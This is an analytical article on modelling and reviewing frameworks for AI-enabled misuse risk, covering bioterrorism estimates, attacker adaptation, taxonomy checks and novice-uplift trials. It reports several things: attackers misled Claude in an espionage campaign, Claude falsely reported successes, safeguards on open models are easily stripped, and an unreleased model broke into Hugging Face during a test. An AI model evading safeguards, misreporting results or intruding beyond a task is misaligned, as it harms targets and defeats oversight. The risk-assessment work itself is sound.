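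The share of people who try is the hardest factor to estimate. Past attempts to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons suggest about 0.01 per million STEM graduates a year, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggests about 0.1. Righetti settles on 0.03 for STEM graduates and ten times as much for biology PhDs, who are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. The survey gave much higher figures, from 1 to 100 per million for PhDs. He gives these less weight because some seem unreasonable and he suspects that respondents misread the question.

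That decision affects AI's apparent importance as well as the size of the risk. If the share of PhDs who try to cause an epidemic were 1 per million instead of 0.3, the annual chance would be 0.43% without AI and 1.7% with it. AI would then multiply the risk by four instead of seven, because more of the danger would come from experts who need it less. A higher estimate of how many experts would try therefore raises the baseline risk and lowers AI's relative effect.

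Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles. Of those willing to spend one month, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In the survey, most of the novices' chance of success came from the few who would keep going for at least six months. An AI system that only helped people in their second year would reach hardly anyone, so to change the risk much, it would have to help novices before they gave up. This is why the threshold specifies three months. Researchers can check this part of the estimate in trials with novices, but not the share who would try.

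### How far AI would be necessary or sufficient

The formulas from Tian and Pearl turn Righetti's two annual chances into statements about causation. With 1.05% as the chance of an epidemic with AI and 0.15% without it:

Probability of necessity = (1.05 − 0.15) / 1.05 = 0.86

Probability of sufficiency = (1.05 − 0.15) / (100 − 0.15) = 0.009

In the model, if a lone attacker causes an epidemic in a world where AI has crossed both thresholds, there is an 86% chance that it would not have happened without the AI. But in a year that would have had no such epidemic without AI, adding the AI would cause one only 0.9% of the time.

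These figures describe years, not individual attackers. "Needing AI" covers more than technical help, because it includes cases where the attacker tried only because AI made the task no longer look hopeless. An investigator who looked only for useful advice in the attacker's chat records could miss some of these cases.

The calculation assumes that the two worlds differ only in the AI and its effects. Righetti built the model that way, but in reality laboratory methods, screening by suppliers and the number of people with degrees will change over the same years. The calculation also assumes that AI never prevents an epidemic. If it did, 86% would be only a lower limit. The result also depends on the two annual chances. The reviewers' combined medians of 0.1% and 0.6% give 83%, while the six specialists' medians of 0.2% and 0.6% give 67%.

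### Attackers who adapt

All of these calculations give each factor a probability, as if an attacker were a machine part with a known failure rate. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council criticised this approach in its review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. The committee wanted models that represented terrorists' decisions instead of fixed odds, because terrorists choose what to do partly by looking at what defenders have done. In the same year the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected to the common formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence". He argued that the threat to a target depends on how vulnerable the target is and what an attacker would gain by hitting it, so it can't be treated as a separate number.

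Suppose attackers have two routes. In the past, 80% have taken the first, which works 10% of the time, and 20% have taken the second, which works 8% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, an average of 9.6 succeed. A government then guards the first route so well that it works only 1% of the time. If attackers choose routes in the same proportions as before, as an analyst using fixed probabilities would assume, successes fall to 2.4, a cut of 75%. If they all switch to the second route, successes fall only to 8, a cut of about 17%.

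The number of attempts can also change with the chance of success. If it rises in proportion, doubling the chance of success quadruples the number of successful attacks, and halving it cuts them to a quarter. A model with a fixed number of attempts would then understate both the harm from AI and the benefit of a safeguard. Murray and colleagues acknowledge leaving out this connection, though they expect more people to attack when success becomes more likely. Righetti includes it by doubling the share of STEM graduates and others who try, but the factor of two is his own judgement.

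Data go out of date for the same reason. Murray and colleagues note that one ransomware group used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. A model that still required successful encryption would underestimate the group's chances of success.

Defenders of fixed-probability models reply that the models should be simple and open enough for critics to change the numbers. Righetti reports that researchers on terrorism risk recommend this, along with written discussion of the threat and estimates from a representative range of experts. An online version of his model lets readers enter their own values, which helps them find the source of a disagreement. For instance, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models, and a reader can trace the difference to their inputs. But critics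 may be able to change only the numbers, which doesn't fix a model whose structure is wrong.

Ranges help when the analyst is unsure of a value, but they don't by themselves account for attackers who switch routes. If she replaces the 80% who take the first route with a range of 60% to 90%, no run of the simulation will include the case in which everyone takes the second. She can widen the range to include zero, but she also has to make the percentage depend on the defence, because attackers abandon the first route only when someone guards it.

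A **game-theoretic model** makes that connection by working out the attacker's best choice for each possible defence. Suppose the government can lower the two success rates by nine percentage points in total. It can use all nine on the first route, as before, or bring both routes down to 4.5%:

| Defence | Successes per 100 attempts if attackers keep their habits | Successes if they choose the easier route |
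|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 10 |
| All on the first route | 2.4 | 8 |
| Spread over both | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The government should concentrate on the first route if attackers have fixed habits, but protect both routes if attackers adapt. The same success rates therefore lead to different advice under the two models, which is the strongest reason to take the objection seriously.

A weakness of game-theoretic models is that they require information about what attackers want and how much they can find out. Many assume that attackers see the defences and choose well. But Aum Shinrikyo kept returning to biological weapons after they had failed, and many lone attackers reveal their plans to others. Such people may not notice that one route has become easier, or may care more about using a particular weapon than about succeeding. For them, the column with fixed habits could be more accurate.

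An analyst can calculate both columns and treat them as the two ends of a range. In this example, spreading the defence is the safer choice for a government that doesn't know its attackers, since it prevents 2.1 fewer successful attacks if they keep their habits but 3.5 more if they adapt. If the same defence comes out best in both columns, the analyst doesn't need to work out how far the attackers will adapt.

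## Checking whether the framework is sound

People who build a framework are badly placed to find its faults because they know what they meant by every entry. A reviewer who had no part in the work can check its reliability and validity, which Kasirzadeh distinguishes in treating AI companies' safety policies as instruments for measuring a risk that nobody can observe directly. A measure is reliable if different people who use it get the same result, and valid if the result reflects what they want to measure. Bathroom scales that always show three kilos too many are reliable but not valid, as is a framework that leads ten analysts to the same wrong answer.

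### A place for every factor

The reviewer can begin by checking that each factor in an attack, such as the supplier's refusal in the invented case, belongs to exactly one category. This test doesn't apply to the attack as a whole, which involves factors from many categories.

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, give rules for deciding when a classification is finished. People build one in rounds, sorting some cases, changing the categories and sorting again. In short, they can stop when:

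- they have examined every case or a representative sample
- the last round did not add, merge or split any categories
- every category contains at least one case
- no category duplicates another

They should also judge whether the classification is concise, comprehensive, easy to extend, good at telling cases apart and useful for explaining them.

The rule against empty categories is too strict for catastrophes, since a category may be empty only because the disaster hasn't happened yet. An analyst can keep such a category if she writes down the path to harm she has in mind.

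A round of sorting that leads to no changes is also weaker evidence than it seems. If one factor in twenty fits no category, a reviewer who sorts 50 more factors has an 8% chance of seeing no misfits. If only one in a hundred fits no category, the chance is about 60%.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of a coverage test. It describes a public MIT database of 1,725 risks collected from 74 documents, most of which contain lists or classifications of AI risks. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk (entity), whether the outcome is intentional (intent), and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment (timing). The researchers developed this taxonomy by revising an older scheme over three rounds until it stopped changing.

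The researchers could code 1,480 of the risks, or 86%. Of the rest, 136 had too little information and 87 weren't risks by their definition, such as an entry that read only "Governance - Regulation". Some descriptions were too broad, such as damage to political and economic institutions. Most of these failures come from the source documents rather than the taxonomy.

The 86% makes the framework look better than it is, though, because each question also allows the answer "Other", which covers anything mixed or unclear. The coders used it for 20% of risks on entity, 30% on intent and 25% on timing. Adding up the published percentages shows that only about half of the coded risks got a specific answer to all three questions. Another 8% got "Other" on all three, so coding them revealed almost nothing about their causes. A reviewer should count how often coders use a catch-all category, as well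 as how often they can't code a factor at all.

A framework can also cover many cases without distinguishing between them. Misuse is human and intentional by definition and mostly happens after deployment, and 18% of the coded risks share that combination, which includes both petty fraud and a state weapons programme. This isn't a flaw in the original taxonomy, which is meant for all AI risks, but anyone who applied it only to misuse would put nearly every case in the same category.

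A second taxonomy in the repository sorts risks by type of harm, and its categories overlap. One covers people who use AI to develop weapons, and another covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities, including weapons development. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and put each risk where it fits best. That is reasonable in a catalogue, but a risk model could count the same weapons advice twice.

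The seven categories suggested earlier for misuse, from the attacker's aims to background conditions, also have a weakness. A specialist who joins an attacker belongs under "attacker's own skill and resources" only if resources include people. Adding a sentence to the definition to say whether they do would fix this.

Reviewers can find gaps in a framework faster by using examples they already know should fit. When Slattery and colleagues searched for documents, software ranked thousands of articles by likely relevance, and two reviewers read down the list. They had met three of their four conditions for stopping: they had read over a tenth of the articles, they had read more than twice the number they expected to be relevant, and the last 50 were all irrelevant. The fourth condition was finding four key papers, and one was still missing because a software fault had placed it several thousand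 articles further down. After they switched to another ranking method, both reviewers found it within two articles. A framework's reviewer can similarly hold back some factors from past cases and check that each has a place.

### Whether two people sort alike

Even if every factor has a place, two people may disagree about where it is. They can test this by sorting the same factors separately. The percentage on which they agree is misleading, because they would agree on some by luck. **Cohen's kappa**, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

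Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two analysts each sort 100 factors that concern an AI system into "model capability" or "access and safeguards":

| | Second analyst: capability | Second analyst: access |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst: capability | 40 | 20 |
| First analyst: access | 10 | 30 |

The two analysts agreed on 70 of the 100 factors. The first analyst chose "capability" 60% of the time and the second 50%. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "capability" for 30% of the factors (0.6 × 0.5) and "access" for 20% (0.4 × 0.5), so they would have agreed on 50%. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

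When one answer is rare, two reviewers can agree on a high percentage of articles and still have a very low kappa. Before the main search, two members of Slattery's team separately judged whether the same 23 articles were relevant, and agreed on 21, or 91%. If they both accepted ten articles, both rejected eleven, and each accepted one that the other rejected, kappa would be 0.83. If they both rejected 21 and each accepted one that the other rejected, kappa would be −0.05, because they would never have agreed that an article was relevant. The second pattern is quite possible, because the 23 articles were a random sample from a search in which very few were relevant.

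Records of AI use pose the same problem. If two in every 100 suspicious chat logs contain a serious plan, two analysts who call every log harmless will agree 100% of the time and miss every serious plan.

A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed some with the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally tested whether independent users would sort new risks consistently. Other coders might have produced rather different percentages for intent, which was unclear for three risks in ten.

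The pattern of disagreements shows what to repair. In the example, the first analyst often chose "capability" where the second chose "access". They may have been thinking of a system that answers a harmful question, with one analyst focusing on the system's knowledge and the other on its failure to refuse. If so, both are right, because the entry contains two factors and needs to be split. The analysts should then test the new definitions on new factors, since they will remember discussing the old ones.

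It is even more important that analysts agree on how the factors combine. Two analysts may both file expert training under the attacker's skill, but if only one thinks an attacker can do without it, they will draw different fault trees. They can calculate kappa for the labels "necessary", "replaceable" and "merely helpful" in the same way.

Estimates can agree closely and still be wrong. Murray and colleagues found that switching from one hacking benchmark to another changed their simulated experts' estimates of AI's effect by at most 3.6 percentage points. But some of the simulated experts' estimates were far below the human experts', so at least one group must have been consistently wrong.

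### Whether each factor names a change

To check whether an entry is a causal risk factor and not just a correlate, a reviewer can try to write it in the form "If this changed from A to B, this actor would be more (or less) likely to cause this harm, because of this step." Entries that can't be written this way usually need to be revised or removed.

| Entry | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier doesn't check licences | Passes: a check would stop the order | None |
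| Progress in AI | Fails: it doesn't say what changes | Name the ability, such as guiding a novice through practical work |
| The attacker used a chatbot | Fails: he might have done as well without it | State what help he got and what he would have used instead |
| The model is dangerous | Fails: it only restates the possible harm | Name what the model can do and for whom |
| Competition between developers | Passes only with a missing step added | Link it to shorter testing or weaker safeguards |

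The MIT causal taxonomy fails this test despite its name. "Human, intentional, after deployment" describes a class of risks but doesn't name anything someone could change. The coders also recorded how each document presented a risk, without judging whether its account of the cause was correct.

The reviewer shouldn't demand that every factor cause the harm directly, since that would exclude competition between developers and most other background conditions. Kasirzadeh suggests using software to simulate long causal chains, but concedes that predicting indirect effects far ahead is enormously complex. The reviewer can at least ask for a reason for each extra link and the evidence behind it.

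If the framework includes a numerical model, the reviewer can remove one factor at a time and recalculate. In the invented fault tree for an attacker with AI help, removing the attacker's own training lowers the chance of success from 3.3% to 2.9%, and removing materials lowers it to zero. If removing a factor changes nothing, either the factor doesn't matter for this outcome or the analyst forgot to connect it.

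Safety engineers use hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) to find the opposite fault, a change that matters but isn't in the model. They apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process and ask what could follow. For the licence check, "no" and "less" lead to the careless supplier. With "more", checks could become so slow that honest customers turn to unlicensed sellers, and an attacker might then find more of those sellers to buy from. A framework would miss this effect if it included stricter checks only as a protection.

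### Planting errors

The next test checks the reviewers themselves, and an experiment by Murray and colleagues is worth copying. They hid three false probabilities among twelve and rewrote the explanation for each so that it looked as well argued as the true ones. They warned a cybersecurity specialist that the scenario might contain false values, but gave him no other details. He disputed all three. For one probability, which they had raised from 50% to 85%, he suggested 60%. He thought another, raised from 70% to 90%, was a little high.

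He caught every false figure, but his success rate on the true ones matters too, and Murray and colleagues publish his comments only on the three they had changed. A reviewer who disputes everything will catch every error. The table shows how often someone who picked figures at random would include all three false ones:

| Figures disputed, out of twelve | Chance of catching all three |
|---|---|
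| 3 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 9% |
| 9 | 38% |
| 12 | 100% |

If he disputed only the three false figures, he probably didn't find them by luck. But three errors are too few to show how many he would normally catch. A reviewer who misses half of all errors still has a one in eight chance of catching all three. The warning may also have made him more suspicious than usual. One specialist's result doesn't show how others would do, especially in biology, where the evidence is thinner.

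The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the nine figures nobody changed are accurate. If the team and the specialist share a mistaken belief, he will accept a wrong estimate as readily as a right one.

A larger version could plant faults in the structure as well as the numbers. The organiser might delete a necessary condition, replace an AND with an OR, enter one factor twice under different names or add a factor that is only a correlate. Five reviewers with four faults each would provide 20 chances to catch one. If they caught all 20, a true catch rate below 86% would be unlikely, assuming the results were independent. Some reviewers should get a clean copy, to show how often they object to unaltered entries. The organiser also needs a list of every planted fault, to remove them all afterwards.

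### Comparing the framework with real events

All these tests compare the framework with people's judgements. Comparing it with a real attack adds outside evidence, provided the reviewer finalises the framework first. Otherwise, the reviewer can easily stretch a vague entry until it seems to have covered the attack all along.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's Claude system for espionage against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. The attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude sometimes reported successes it hadn't achieved, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

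| Factor in the campaign | How earlier frameworks would have handled it |
|---|---|
| A state sponsor | Developers' lists concentrate on actors with few resources, so many would have missed it |
| Safeguards that the attackers got past | Listed, though often without saying which actors the safeguards can stop |
| A system that acts largely by itself | Missing from the misuse function in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* |
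| False results from the system | No obvious place in the seven categories for misuse |
| Detection by the developer | The seven categories assign detection to police, hospitals and network defenders |

The seven categories therefore need two changes. "Model capability" should include how reliable the system is, because false results are an obstructive factor. The developer should also be counted among those who can detect an attack.

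The case also raises a question about how much weight each factor deserves. In Murray and colleagues' cyber models, AI *reduced* the expected harm from state espionage, partly by misleading skilled attackers. Claude did mislead these attackers at times, but a well-resourced group still chose to give AI most of the work, which is hard to reconcile with AI hindering such groups. Murray and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report as evidence that AI is already raising cyber risk. The case doesn't refute their estimate, though, because nobody knows how many of the organisations the group would have attacked, or broken into, without AI. Estimating a factor's weight takes many cases, even though one can be enough to show that a list omits the factor.

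The campaign is also weak evidence about catastrophes, since no known damage from it comes near the thresholds developers use. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic. A developer can report only the misuse it notices, so a framework fitted closely to reports like Anthropic's would exaggerate how often developers detect misuse.

Reviewers should also test the framework on some cases it ought to exclude. A good example is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which an unreleased OpenAI model carried out during a test. No person set out to cause that harm, so a misuse framework should exclude it. In the MIT taxonomy, the entity is an AI system and the timing is before deployment, but coders could disagree about intent because the break-in may have been a deliberate step by the model, even though OpenAI didn't intend it.

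Predictions are a stricter test than past cases, because nobody can adjust the framework to fit an event that hasn't happened. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that ransomware groups will each carry out substantially more attacks once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. The researchers expect an increase large enough for security firms to notice. If a model predicted ten times the damage and consistent records showed no change, the researchers would count that as strong evidence against the model.

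A correct prediction would be harder to interpret because AI systems and attacks are both changing, so attacks might increase for another reason. Murray and colleagues advise recording what the best open and closed models could do at each date. They also hope to publish predictions for experiments with human users before the results are known, which would remove much of this difficulty.

### What the field hasn't settled

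Some faults will remain even after careful review because nobody yet knows how to fix them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* sorts the difficulties at each stage of risk management into three kinds: experts disagree, established methods don't suit frontier AI, or companies don't apply what others already know. It leaves the solutions to the people who would have to carry them out.

Companies neglect affordances and context when they look for sources of risk, and a reviewer can reasonably mark a framework down for this. Complex interactions and unknown risks are harder to account for, because established methods capture them poorly. A fishbone diagram, for example, traces an event back to its possible causes, which is useful under great uncertainty but unsuited to feedback such as competition between developers. Taxonomies help reduce blind spots, but they can look complete even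 when no data supports them.

Counting past incidents is a poor way to estimate how likely each kind of misuse is. Many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention instead of the most probable or most severe ones. Even a complete record would omit kinds of attack that haven't happened yet.

The other gap concerns safeguards, many of which are new. Some have no sustained record in real use, and experts don't agree on how to describe their effectiveness. This uncertainty can dominate an estimate. If a safeguard might stop anywhere from 60% to 99% of 1,000 attempts, between 10 and 400 could get through. A reviewer should object to a single figure here unless strong evidence supports it.

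An estimate of added risk needs to include its baseline, because developers compare a new model with anything from human performance to a competitor's model.

### A reviewer's checklist

| Check | What to do | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Try a case of misuse, an accident and a case of misalignment | The framework accepts all three |
| Coverage | Sort factors that the author has never seen | Many end up under "Other" |
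| Overlap | Look for one fact under two names | Deleting one entry leaves its effect in place |
| Agreement | Have two people sort and label the factors separately | Kappa is low, or disagreements cluster between two categories |
| Causal content | Write each factor as a change from A to B | Nobody can say what B would be |
| Connections | Delete each factor and recalculate | The result stays the same, or falls to zero when a substitute exists |
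| Reviewers | Plant faults, and give some reviewers a clean copy | They miss faults or object to everything |
| Past events | Fix the framework, then apply it to new cases | Important factors have no place |
| Predictions | Write down what should happen, by when and in which records | No result would count against the framework |
| Likelihood | Ask for the baseline, the range and the evidence | A single figure stands alone |

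The reviewer should date the results and repeat the checks when a much more capable system appears or an attack takes a route the framework doesn't list. If time is short, the reviewer should check the causal content and connections before the categories. A factor in the wrong category is easy to move, but a useless safeguard can look decisive if the model omits a substitute that attackers could use to get around it.

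## Using the framework to design and read evaluations

Each factor in an attack requires its own kind of evidence. In the invented case, a written exam for the AI system would have shown that it could produce a sound plan, but not that the man would handle his materials badly or that the supplier would turn him down. To learn about the handling, researchers would have to watch people like him work in a laboratory. To learn about the suppliers, they could place test orders without a licence.

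| Factor | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aims | Threats, foiled plots, suspicious requests to AI systems | People who keep their plans to themselves |
| Attacker's own skill | How volunteers perform without AI | People more determined than a paid volunteer |
| Model capability | Tests with safeguards off and extra tools attached | Whether a novice could make use of the ability |
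| Access and safeguards | Testers' attempts to get past refusals | Methods the testers didn't try |
| Materials | Test orders to suppliers | Sellers nobody thought to test |
| Detection and response | Exercises with police, hospitals or network defenders | How they react when they aren't expecting anything |

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist interviewed in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long path to an attack. Testing the whole path is very hard, so evaluators rely on snapshots of parts of it. Her team also found that removing the safeguards from openly available models was trivial and cheap. Testing such a model with its safeguards on therefore measures an obstacle that a capable attacker won't face.

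### Three stages of evidence

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, sort evidence about misuse into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

**Plausibility** is whether a system can do the harmful thing even once. Testers usually assess it by red-teaming, which means playing the attacker and trying to get dangerous help from the system. They can do this quickly and before release, but one success shows little about how useful the system would be. In a 2023 exercise that Goldstein and Sastry discuss, students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The result drew policymakers' attention, although nobody had checked whether the students could have found the same information with a search engine.

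**Performance** is how well, reliably and cheaply the system does a task compared with other tools. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, experiments with volunteers and estimates of what an attacker would save. A benchmark's answers may have been in the model's training data, and a good score doesn't guarantee good work in changing conditions. Experiments with people are more realistic, but the volunteers work on safe substitute tasks because no one can ethically give real attackers an AI system to see what they do with it.

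**Observed use** is whether people misuse the system in practice. Developers can monitor their own services, journalists and other investigators can look for traces elsewhere, and researchers can compare cases in incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what each user wanted, who the user was and how often such use occurs. They imagine evaluators who worry that terrorists will ask an AI system to invent a chemical weapon, while actual terrorists use it to plan the timing and logistics of an attack, so a chemistry benchmark would measure the wrong factor.

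Observed use is the most direct evidence of what attackers want, but undetected attackers may differ from those investigators catch, and attackers who ignored an older model may adopt a better one. There is almost no observed use to study for biological catastrophes. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened yet.

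Evidence from one stage doesn't make up for a gap in another. If testers have shown that a system can write a sound plan, and monitoring has found people asking for one, it's still unclear whether the plan would improve on what those people could find for themselves. All three stages also cover only the harms that somebody thought to examine, so they could miss one like Goldstein and Sastry's example of an AI system that imitates voices and breaks into air traffic radio. A causal framework helps because an analyst can go through it factor by factor, looking for steps that have no evidence at any stage.

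### When a missing capability is enough

Evaluators sometimes want to show that a system is safe because it can't do something. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every route by which the system could help this actor cause this harm requires a certain capability.
2. The system lacks that capability.
3. Therefore the system can't help this actor cause this harm.

If every route to a harm requires a particular capability, a test showing that a system lacks it rules out that harm from the system, whatever else the system can do. A test showing that the system has the capability proves much less, since the attacker may still lack materials or be caught.

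Developers used to rely on arguments like this. According to METR (2026), they could point out that AI systems did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, which helped to rule out serious risks. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so the second premise no longer held. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training. The companies were responding to the loss of a safety argument and had not found that novices had become dangerous.

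The first premise fails when the analyst has overlooked a route. For example, a developer might argue that its system can't coach anyone through laboratory work because it can't interpret photographs of an experiment. But a user could still get coaching without photographs, by describing what he sees in words, or by watching a video and asking the system only about the parts he doesn't understand.

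The second premise fails when the system has an ability that the testers didn't bring out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. A different prompt can be enough to reveal the ability, and they mention research in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance. More attempts can also reveal it. If a system succeeds at a task 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it will fail 50 tests in a row. A user who tried 200 times would have a 98% chance of at least one success, though they would also need to recognise it.

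Added tools can have a larger effect. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can increasingly run specialised biological design workflows by themselves, so someone who couldn't operate biological design software may no longer need to learn how. Testing the same model as a plain chatbot would miss this, and the result could become misleading once someone connected the model to the software.

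Testers can strengthen the second premise by trying to disprove it. They can train the model further on the task, attach tools and allow retries. If the model still fails, it is unlikely to succeed without that help. Goldstein and Sastry also suggest a safety margin, treating a model that is close to having a capability as if it already had it. The written argument should state the tools, the extra training and the number of attempts, because the inability holds under those conditions.

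If an analyst is 90% sure of each of two premises, she can be only about 80% sure of a conclusion that depends on both, because either premise could be false. That may be enough confidence when the possible harm is small, but not when it could kill millions.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For the invented man, the decisive question about AI was whether it could make up for his lack of practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that factor directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

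The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but no training in laboratory methods. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

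| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI group did finish the cell task about six days sooner and generally got further through the tasks, with more people completing each of 21 steps out of the 22 that the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean that AI made no difference, and ranges from a modest hindrance to a more than twofold benefit.

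Small effects on individual tasks could still compound. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The pooled model gives a lower figure for the core sequence, 1.32, but its interval again runs from below 1 to more than 2.

"No significant difference" is also a weaker result than it sounds. The researchers planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

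The result is more informative about large effects. Righetti, a senior author on the trial, had set the laboratory threshold in his bioterrorism model at ten extra successes per hundred science graduates. A rough calculation from the trial's counts puts AI's effect on the core sequence between a loss of ten percentage points and a gain of seven, so a gain of ten points is unlikely with those models under those conditions.

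The control group's results also matter. Righetti assumed in his model that 1% of graduates could make a virus without AI, while 6.6% of the trial's internet group completed the core sequence. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the trial used simplified, separate tasks. But if novices are more capable than he assumed, the baseline risk is higher and AI has less room to increase it.

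### What the trial held fixed

The participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, hide from anyone or want to hurt people. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment, so the man in the invented case would not have faced his supplier's refusal. With the classifiers off, safeguards were also less of an obstacle than they would be for an ordinary user. This is good experimental design because it isolates the effect of advice on practical work, but it also means the trial can't show how likely a novice is to carry out an attack, with or without AI.

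Even with everything else held fixed, the result could change with newer models. METR notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. How far the finding applies to later models depends on why the novices failed, and there are two main explanations.

Novices may have failed mainly because they lacked tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists also lacked. If so, better written advice would change little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Yet more than half of the internet group managed the cell-growing task, which experts had expected to be difficult because it requires tacit knowledge. At least for some tasks, the need for tacit knowledge may be a lower barrier than the history of failed weapons programmes suggests.

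The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA task, the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but got the list right about as often. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models, found that incorrect advice was frequent, and concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. They also report that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the mid-2025 ones.

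To the extent that bad advice held novices back, the trial may already be out of date. But more accurate advice doesn't necessarily make novices more successful, because they may still misunderstand it or carry it out badly. No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced models.

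### Why novices did so much better on screen

A second experiment from February 2026 seems to contradict the first. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

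The two results are compatible because they concern different factors. Zhang and colleagues measured knowledge and planning, which AI could supply directly, while Hong and colleagues measured what people could do with that help in a laboratory. In the invented case, the first experiment corresponds to the man's sound plan and the second to his poor handling.

The experiments also differed in who took part. In Zhang and colleagues' study, ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical training did the coding tasks. Some had experience testing language models. Better use of AI might explain part of the gap between the studies, but many participants still used it poorly. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

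According to Hindustan Times, experts averaged 22% on one virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61%. The gap suggests that novices failed to use much of the help available, though it exaggerates the loss because the models tested alone were newer than those the novices had used. Still, a benchmark score for a model alone can overstate what a novice would achieve with it today, while giving early warning of what novices might achieve once they learn when to rely on it.

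### Measuring the person and the AI together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose making such comparisons standard. They argue that developers mostly test what a model produces, when the danger lies in what a person can do with it. Their central measure is the harmful capability uplift ratio:

Uplift ratio = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

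Every study should have at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-only condition is easy to leave out, but it shows whether the person contributes anything. If the AI alone does as well as people with the AI, a refusal or a technical fault would stop most users. If people with the AI do better than both other groups, the user's judgement matters too, and the result may depend heavily on who the users are.

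The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead when few people succeed. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the AI has created a new threat. In a small study, this can easily happen by chance. If 2% of people could do the task unaided, a control group of 76 would still have a 22% chance of containing no successes. One success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite, even though the AI might have had no effect. Reporting the difference in percentage points beside the ratio prevents the ratio from misleading readers.

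Vaccaro and colleagues also want safety evaluators to worry more about missing a real effect than about claiming one that isn't there, which reverses the usual priority in science. They recommend recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. If a study finds no effect, researchers should then test whether any effect that exists is small enough to ignore, using a limit set in advance.

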